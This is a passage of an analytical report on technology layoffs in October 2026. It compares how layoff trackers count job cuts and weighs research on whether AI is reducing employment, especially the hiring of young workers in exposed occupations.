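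To reach 5,000, NDTV Profit's total must include at least 800 job cuts at other companies, or about 1,400 if the lower estimates are right. According to *Tech Layoffs 2026* (Gonzales, 2026), the video-game publisher Electronic Arts also cut jobs in October, which may account for some of them. The total may also include Salesforce's 133 cuts, which took effect on 5 October. The rest probably came from tracker entries for smaller companies. An industry with thousands of employers could easily have made this many additional cuts, so the total is plausible, but it is too rough to compare closely with other months.

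### Where the errors come in

Some reports, including Hindustan Times' *Amazon layoffs hit India again as company cuts 1,000 jobs globally* (2026), treated Amazon's upper limit of 1,000 job cuts as the actual number. If Amazon cut about 600 jobs in its shop division, a tally that uses 1,000 is too high by 400, or 8% of NDTV Profit's total.

Other reports counted planned cuts as jobs already lost. In *October Tech Layoffs 2026*, Nayak (2026) wrote that over 5,000 technology jobs "were lost" worldwide that month. But eBay and HubSpot, whose cuts together make up about a third of the 5,000, expect to complete most of them in the first quarter of 2027. The headline also attributes the whole total to Amazon, Netflix and eBay, which account for at most about two thirds of it.

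Some announced cuts do not result in anyone losing a job. The exchange operator CME Group notes in its guide to the Challenger figures that employers may include vacancies they will not fill and hiring plans they have dropped, and may cancel a cut if circumstances change. *Is Tech On It's Way To 500,000 Layoffs?* (McIntyre, 2026) goes much further in mixing categories, discussing Oracle's 21,000 actual cuts alongside buyout offers to 60,000 people at Microsoft and 600,000 workers whom Amazon might not need to hire by 2033. Employees can turn down a buyout, and the Amazon figure covers possible future jobs, not existing ones.

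Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts cuts by employers based in the United States, which leaves out TomTom, but it does not seem to limit the count to American jobs. Trading Economics' *October US Job Cuts Reach 22-Year High* shows that Challenger's technology total for January 2026 included 16,000 jobs at Amazon, which was the company's worldwide figure.

Trackers also define "technology company" differently. Netflix makes films and series, and most of Amazon's employees work in warehouses and delivery. Challenger files Amazon under technology but has separate categories for financial technology, media and retail, so a payments company or a streaming service could fit more than one category. The job-market site TrueUp counts layoffs at technology companies whatever the employee's job, so it would include a recruiter at Netflix but not a programmer at a bank.

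### October compared with the rest of 2026

| Tracker | What it counts | Period in 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrueUp | Announced cuts at technology companies, in any kind of job | To 23 October | 196,349 |
| Challenger | Cuts announced by US-based technology employers | To 31 October | About 171,500 |
| Crunchbase | Technology workers laid off in the United States | January to August | At least 94,046 |

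Over the eight months that Crunchbase covers, Challenger counted about 155,000 technology job cuts, roughly 65% more than Crunchbase, so Crunchbase's shorter period is not the main reason its total is lower. Much of the difference is probably due to Challenger's use of worldwide totals, because the largest technology employers have staff in many countries.

Gonzales reported the TrueUp figure, which averages about 20,000 job cuts a month. NDTV Profit's 5,000 would be a quarter of that, or 2.5% of TrueUp's total for the year up to 23 October. The two counts use different methods, but probably not different enough to make October a heavy month for job cuts.

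October's total was also low compared with Challenger's figures for earlier months. Technology companies announced 38,242 cuts in May, the sector's highest monthly total since August 2024, according to *AI Is Now The Leading Reason Cited For Layoffs* (2026). They announced 33,361 in April and 22,291 in January, when Amazon alone accounted for more than three times NDTV Profit's October total.

The firm's technology figure for October can be estimated from its other reports. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) gives 178,450 technology cuts for the year through November, including 6,949 in November. *美国9月企业裁员人数创四年同期新低，但招聘意愿降至十五年同期低谷* (李, 2026) puts technology's share of the 573,195 cuts in the first nine months at 29%. Subtracting the November and nine-month figures leaves between about 2,400 and 8,100 for October, a wide range because the 29% is rounded. NDTV Profit's total falls near the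 middle of that range.

*U.S. Companies Announce Fewest October Job Cuts in Three Years* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that US-based employers across all industries announced 43,994 cuts in October 2026, the fewest for that month since 2023. They had announced 153,074 in October 2025. October 2026 attracted attention largely because Amazon, Netflix and eBay all announced cuts within two weeks.

Blake (2026) reported in *List of companies laying off employees in December* that employers announced 617,189 cuts from January to October, 44% fewer than a year earlier. But the 2025 total included nearly 294,000 cuts that Challenger attributed to the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's drive to shrink the federal government. Technology cuts, by contrast, rose 16% in the first eleven months of 2026.

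Blake's own list uses WARN notices to find people who are due to lose their jobs in December, regardless of when their employers announced the cuts. That method counts the first of Amazon's October cuts in Washington State under December, because those employees leave on 7 December.

### How Challenger counts cuts attributed to AI

Challenger sorts announced cuts by the reason the employer gives. Since 2023, it has tracked AI as a separate reason and attributed 214,218 cuts to it, according to 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026).

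| Month | All announced cuts | Attributed to AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 153,074 | 31,039 | 20% |
| April 2026 | 83,387 | 21,490 | 26% |
| May 2026 | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| October 2026 | 43,994 | About 1,300 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |

The October 2025 figure comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *October Challenger Report* (2025). The October 2026 figure is an estimate based on 中财网's report that November's AI count was more than 16 times October's.

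Employers rarely gave AI as a reason for job cuts in October, although many headlines put the cuts next to AI spending. Amazon, Netflix and eBay did not mention AI in their statements either. Netflix and eBay together cut nearly 2,000 jobs, more than Challenger attributed to AI in the whole month. If Challenger counted both companies' cuts worldwide, as it did with Amazon's in January, it cannot have attributed both to AI.

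October was also low by the standards of 2026. Revell (2026) reported in *AI remains top reason for US job cuts for third straight month* that AI was the leading reason for cuts in May, for the third month in a row. The monthly count then dropped. The running total was 112,713 at the end of July and, by subtraction, about 121,400 at the end of October, so employers attributed fewer than 9,000 cuts to AI in those three months combined.

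Employers attributed more job cuts to AI in November than in any month since May. *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (Inland News Today, 2026) quotes Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, as saying, "What is different is who is citing it," and pointing to consumer-goods makers and insurers. The industry totals support his point, because even if technology companies had attributed all 6,949 of their November cuts to AI, about 14,000 of the AI-attributed cuts, or two thirds, would have come from other industries.

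One company can change a monthly figure substantially. In November the household-goods maker Procter & Gamble said it would use automation to reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Challenger reported the plan under the consumer-products industry, whose 16,807 job cuts in November were its most for any month since at least 2012. If that plan makes up much of the AI count, a large part of November's increase is jobs that the company will eliminate over four years, some of which may go when people retire or resign.

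### Why a high count is not a count of jobs replaced

Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts, but the labor data isn’t buying it* (2026) points out that Challenger's count records employers' stated reasons and does not independently measure what caused each cut. The count therefore includes cuts that employers falsely attribute to AI, known as AI washing, and leaves out cuts at companies that replaced people with software without saying so. The true number of jobs replaced could be higher or lower.

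The AI category also includes jobs cut to pay for AI, if the company names AI as its reason. Andy Challenger described such cuts in comments on the April figures, saying that whether or not AI was replacing the individual jobs, "the money for those roles is" being replaced, according to CME Group (2026). The category doesn't separate these cuts from those in which software took over the work.

Layoffs.fyi, a tracker of technology layoffs, uses a looser test. Its founder, Roger Lee, told Crunchbase News that AI was linked to 33% of the layoff events it tracked in 2026, up from 1% in 2024. Because the percentage is based on events, a start-up that dismisses ten people counts as much as Amazon's cut of 16,000. The link can also come from the press rather than the company, so the percentage can rise when reporters mention AI in more of their layoff stories, even if employers have not changed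 what they do or say. Lee said that the largest cases with an AI label did not establish that AI had taken over the dismissed employees' tasks.

Duarte's list of AI-driven layoffs has 150,606 cuts for 2025, almost three times Challenger's 54,836, and 172,871 for 2026 by early October. Duarte's totals are higher partly because he includes foreign companies and counts a multi-year target in full in the year a company announces it. His 2024 total of about 43,000, for example, includes Citigroup's target of cutting 20,000 jobs.

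Duarte also attributes cuts to AI on thin evidence. His list includes all 30,000 jobs that Amazon cut in October 2025 and January 2026, almost a tenth of his total for the two years. He justifies this by saying that Galetti had cited advances in AI as one reason Amazon could work with fewer people, but she did not go that far in either of her memos.

### Asking employers directly

In March 2025, New York State added a question to its WARN form about whether "technological innovation or automation" was a reason for the layoff. Employers that answer yes must specify the technology, such as AI or robots. By early 2026, none of the companies that had filed notices, including Amazon, had answered yes.

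That result is compatible with Challenger's count of 54,836 AI-attributed cuts in 2025, despite the sharp contrast. New York's form covers layoffs in one state and has a box for technology as a cause. A company that cut jobs to pay for data centres, or in the hope of later productivity gains, could truthfully leave the box empty. Employers also have little to gain by officially admitting that machines replaced people. Their unwillingness to make the claim on an official form casts some doubt on the bolder claims they make to investors, but the empty boxes are weak evidence that no automation took place.

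In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require more detailed reporting, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. Under the bill, large companies and federal agencies would report to the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many vacancies they had left unfilled. The Senate referred the bill to a committee. It will lapse unless both houses pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

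Such reports would help show whether a workforce had shrunk or moved to different work, which is the main uncertainty at eBay. They would still rely on each employer's judgement of what AI had caused, and a company that cut jobs for several reasons, as most do, could choose the answer that suited it.

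## What research says about AI and technology jobs

Economists can study AI's effect on jobs without relying on employers' explanations. They rate each occupation's exposure to AI, meaning how much of its work a language model could do or speed up, then compare employment in more and less exposed occupations. Software development and customer service count as highly exposed, while human resources and legal work are harder to classify.

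Most of these studies find no general loss of jobs, but several find that employers are hiring fewer young people in occupations exposed to AI. This drop in hiring differs from the October cuts, in which companies dismissed existing employees.

### Fewer young recruits

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for many large US employers. It follows a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million employees each month, and sorts occupations into fifths by their exposure to AI.

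Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two-fifths of jobs most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in the other jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. Employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the exposed jobs grew about 10%.

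The gap opened because companies hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. The rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs has fallen since 2022, at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. A company that stops recruiting junior programmers has no layoffs to announce, so the change appears in payroll records but not in a layoff tracker.

ADP's clients are not typical of the whole economy. In the American Community Survey, a large government household survey, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths from 2022 to 2024 was 2.2 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP data. But for professional, information and financial services, the two sources nearly agree, at 21.3 and 23.1 points. The finding is therefore more reliable for the sectors that employ most software staff than for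 the country as a whole.

Government records of employers and their staff show a similar result. *You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau working paper by Tucker (2026), compares industries within each state. After statistical adjustment, employment of 22-to-24-year-olds fell 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release in the fifth of state-industry groups most exposed to AI, mainly because hiring dropped.

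The drop in hiring began immediately, when ChatGPT could do little office work unaided, which weakens the case that AI replaced these workers. Employers may have hired less because they expected better software, or something else may already have been reducing their hiring. The ten quarters studied end in mid-2025, before the much more capable tools of 2026.

### The whole workforce

The Budget Lab at Yale University tracks the mix of occupations in the US economy. Its researchers reasoned that if AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people would work in the jobs at greatest risk. They found broad stability over the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release, according to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, June 2026) still cited the Budget Lab's work as evidence that AI exposure and unemployment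 were not linked nationwide.

A stable total can hide a sharp change in a small group. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, so even a large drop in their employment barely changes the total. The Yale and Stanford results are therefore compatible, although newspapers often present them as contradictory.

Programmers are a better test, because AI is especially good at their work. In *AI and Coder Employment*, Crane and Soto (2026) used the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey, to follow occupations where programming is an important skill. The two Federal Reserve economists wanted to know whether AI was reducing programmers' employment or the industries they worked in had stopped growing. They compared the actual number of programmers with the number there would be if programmers had kept the same share of each industry's jobs as it grew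 or shrank.

Even with this adjustment, programmer employment has grown about three percentage points a year more slowly since ChatGPT launched, though the number of programmers was still rising. The Decoder reported the slowdown under the title *US programmer job growth nearly halved since ChatGPT launched*.

The adjustment accounts for a slump that affects everyone in an industry equally, but not for over-hiring of programmers in particular. If companies hired too many programmers during the pandemic but the right number of accountants, the later correction would reduce the proportion of programmers, just as AI would.

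Economists Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs at the investment bank Goldman Sachs compared industries by how widely they use AI. Industries with higher adoption had weaker payroll growth outside manufacturing and higher unemployment, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. They saw AI holding back employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. In June the bank estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries.

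That estimate comes from a model and can include jobs that companies never filled. Goldman's separate total of 208,000 AI-attributed cuts since May 2023 excludes those jobs. The comparison between industries is also hard to interpret, because computing and publishing firms are among the heaviest users of AI and technology firms also did much of the over-hiring. Reversing that over-hiring would produce the same association.

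Goldman also estimates that construction linked to data centres employs 319,000 more people than the normal trend since 2022 would imply. Those jobs offset some of AI's effect on total employment. But they end when the buildings are finished, and few laid-off programmers will move into them.

### Dismissals, and what employers say about them

Unemployment benefit claims are more relevant to the October job cuts, since people usually claim after losing a job. Hyman and colleagues matched Californian claims to the claimants' former occupations. They found no statewide surge in claims from occupations exposed to AI between ChatGPT's release and May 2026. But claims from college-educated workers in highly exposed jobs rose after 2022 and stayed high, while claims from workers in less exposed jobs did not. Claims from exposed workers also rose sharply in the San Francisco Bay Area and were particularly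 high in technology sectors.

This is the best evidence that experienced office workers may be losing their jobs because of AI, and it comes from the kind of place where eBay has its headquarters. Over-hiring would also do the most damage in such places. Equitable Growth's *What federal data collection can tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that claims respond to many other things, including economic disruptions and seasonal trends. In the September update, which came too early to include the October cuts, the three-month average of claims from highly exposed occupations had fallen by 4% to 9%, depending on the measure of exposure.

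Employer surveys are more direct, but they depend on honest and well-informed answers. Davenport and Srinivasan found that executives reported large cuts in anticipation of AI far more often than large cuts because of AI already in use. These anticipatory cuts can appear in employment data as an effect of AI even if no software does the work. They also help explain how employment in jobs exposed to AI could weaken before the tools were good enough to replace anyone.

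Few employers described outright replacement in other surveys. In a Goldman survey that Fortune (2025) reported in October, only 11% of companies were actively linking layoffs to AI. NTD's *Hiring Outlook for College Graduates Worst in 5 Years, US Employers Say* reported another survey, in which 61% of employers said they were not replacing junior roles with AI, 25% were unsure and 14% were discussing it. An employer could truthfully say it was not replacing junior roles with AI and still leave junior posts empty because AI helps its senior staff produce more.

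### The case that AI is already reducing these jobs

The decline in employment among young workers varies with how people use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those where they mostly use it as an aid. Young people's employment fell in the occupations where people most often handed tasks over, but did not fall in the same way where they used AI mainly as an aid. The link between automation and falling employment was weaker among older workers. A general slump in office work would not obviously produce this pattern.

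In the states with the heaviest use of Claude for their size, employment of young people in the jobs most exposed to AI fell about 19%. The states with the lightest use had the smallest decline. Heavy use is also common where technology companies cluster, so this is at best supporting evidence that AI contributed to the decline.

AI's limitations in software are no longer much reason to doubt that it could replace some programming work. AI agents now take on whole programming tasks, writing the code, running it and correcting the errors. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), who are sceptical of mass replacement, chose software as their test in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* because AI's capabilities are most advanced there. The remaining dispute is about how many programmers companies want once each can produce more.

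Suppose each engineer produces 40% more, roughly the gain that Block reported in February. If a company wants 20% more software, it needs 14% fewer engineers, because 1.2 divided by 1.4 is 0.86. If the lower cost leads it to want 60% more software, it needs 14% more engineers.

TPRI (2026), a technology policy research group at Boston University, argues that better tools have usually increased the number of developers by making software cheaper and creating new products. Crane and Soto consider this outcome more likely in the long run, since businesses need time to develop new products. Companies could therefore cut engineers now, and the industry could hire more of them later.

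Sceptics also question the gains. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, cites a report by ActivTrak, a workplace analytics company, that employees who use AI on the job work 90 minutes more a day than those who do not. But the figure measures hours rather than output, and people who work longer hours may be more likely to use AI, so it is weak evidence that a software team of a given size produces no more than before.

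A better objection is that companies may be slow to act on real gains. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Briggs's finding that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in November Goldman described the wave of AI layoffs as delayed and expected employers to keep hiring and firing little for another year. If that pattern holds, AI would affect vacancies more than dismissals while business is good. Amazon, Netflix and eBay were all growing in October, so their cuts do not fit this pattern well.

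### The case for interest rates, over-hiring and other causes

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Higher rates make borrowing more expensive and distant profits less valuable, so companies that had been hiring for future growth have a reason to stop. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes work by Iscenko and Millet, who found that job postings fell more in occupations exposed to AI, but that the drop began before ChatGPT's release.

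Technology companies had also just hired heavily. Employment in the industry followed the rest of the private sector between 2007 and 2019, grew sharply in the early 2020s and has softened since, according to *Class of 2026*, published by the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington research organisation. Remote work is a third possible explanation, because new recruits may learn less when experienced colleagues are not in the office.

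Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations by comparing the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the fifth least exposed. The table shows the shortfall in employment growth for 22-to-25-year-olds from November 2022 to June 2026, after they adjusted for each explanation.

| Adjustment | Shortfall in the most exposed jobs |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
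| Whether people can do the job from home | 17.3 points |
| How often job adverts offer remote work | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9.1 points |
| Interest rates, remote-work adverts and degrees together | 8.0 points |

Interest rates make almost no difference here. The most exposed occupations are generally less sensitive to rates than jobs such as construction, so higher rates should have hurt them less. But the measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may understate the effect on software companies. Tucker gives rates a larger role, attributing up to a quarter of the relative decline in young people's employment to interest-rate policy. However, the Stanford gap continued to widen after rates stabilised and began to fall.

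Studies disagree on how far remote work explains the link between AI exposure and employment. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job adverts, and found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed their method as closely as they could with payroll data and still found a link. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found some connection between remote work and graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026.

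Education is the most serious problem for the AI explanation. Adjusting for it halves the shortfall, and with all three adjustments the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no shortfall at all. If the pandemic left graduates less well prepared, employers might hire fewer of them regardless of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that AI is best at the formal knowledge that colleges teach, so adjusting for degrees may also remove part of AI's own effect. Both arguments are reasonable, and the data cannot show which is right.

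Over-hiring also has a weakness as a general explanation. Young people's employment in exposed jobs boomed early in the pandemic, but by November 2022 it had returned to roughly its 2018–2019 level relative to the least exposed jobs. If the decline were only a correction, it should have ended there, but relative employment fell by about another 17 points. The gap also persists when the researchers exclude technology firms or computer occupations.

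The last test, which removed technology firms from the data, is evidence against the claim that the technology industry alone produced the national pattern. It does not show that technology companies had finished correcting their own over-hiring, because it leaves those companies out. This limit matters for Amazon, whose executives themselves cited over-hiring as a cause.

Unemployment figures also support the sceptics. Since 2022, the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points for the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points for the least exposed, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. EPI found unemployment rising among young people with and without degrees. Fairlie and Wu looked at June to August 2026, the first summer in which they thought AI use might be widespread enough to affect graduates, and found no significant increase in recent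 graduates' unemployment relative to other groups.

*Graduating into Disruption*, a 2026 Census Bureau working paper, helps to reconcile the results. It found that new graduates in the most AI-exposed subjects started out with employment five percentage points lower and earnings 13% lower, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. Unemployment figures can miss much of that loss, because someone who wanted to be a programmer but took a job in a shop is not unemployed.

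Together, the studies make it likely that AI has already reduced the hiring of young people for office jobs exposed to it, though probably by less than the headline figure of 19%. There is less evidence that AI has led companies to dismiss experienced staff, and most of it comes from places and industries where over-hiring was also common.

### Customer service, human resources and legal work

Among the departments that lost jobs in October, the evidence that AI is weakening employment is strongest for software, followed by customer service. Both Goldman and the Stanford researchers identify weaker employment in customer service. AI is therefore a plausible influence on Amazon's first October round, although the reports of that round do not specify what the dismissed employees did.

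The research offers no particular reason to blame AI for the legal jobs that Netflix cut. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list lawyers among the office occupations with relatively low exposure to AI, and Goldman's list of affected occupations does not include legal work. But in-house legal departments also employ people who search documents and prepare standard contracts, and AI may affect them more.

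Human resources is also missing from that list. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that hiring rates have fallen since 2022 across age groups and levels of exposure to AI. This supports the ordinary explanation for cuts to recruiters, which is that companies are hiring fewer people. AI may have caused part of that slowdown, so recruiters could lose their jobs because of AI even if it does none of their work.

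In August 2026, Goldman described AI's effects on jobs as limited to a narrow set of industries and workers. By late October, according to Wilkins, Goldman reported in a memo that the effects had spread from technology to finance, telecommunications and administrative services. This spread makes AI a more plausible influence on office departments generally, but the administrative services industry is not the same as the human-resources department of a technology company.

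### Why an average cannot explain one company's cut

Even a precise estimate of AI's average effect would not show what caused a particular job cut. Researchers assign exposure scores by occupation, so a programmer whose employer has replaced half the team with AI agents gets the same score as one whose employer forbids such agents. ADP removes the names of firms from its records, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not compare companies that had adopted AI with those that had not.

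An average can also hide opposite changes at different companies. If AI allows five companies to cut 100 programmers each while five others each hire 100 to build new products, total employment stays the same even though 500 people have lost their jobs because of AI. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) notes that Johnston and Makridis found AI exposure associated with rising employment in whole sectors through 2024. That finding is of little use for judging what happened at any particular employer.

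Goldman's estimate can't be used to tell whether AI caused a particular company's cuts. Its figure of 11,000 jobs a month would amount to 132,000 a year, against about 960 at Netflix, so it would hardly change whether AI caused all of the Netflix cuts or none of them. A company can also cut jobs for reasons unrelated to AI in an occupation that AI is shrinking elsewhere.

When eBay dismisses an engineer, the work could pass to software, to a colleague in India or to nobody. US payroll data would show one fewer engineer in each case, so information about what happened to the work would be more useful.
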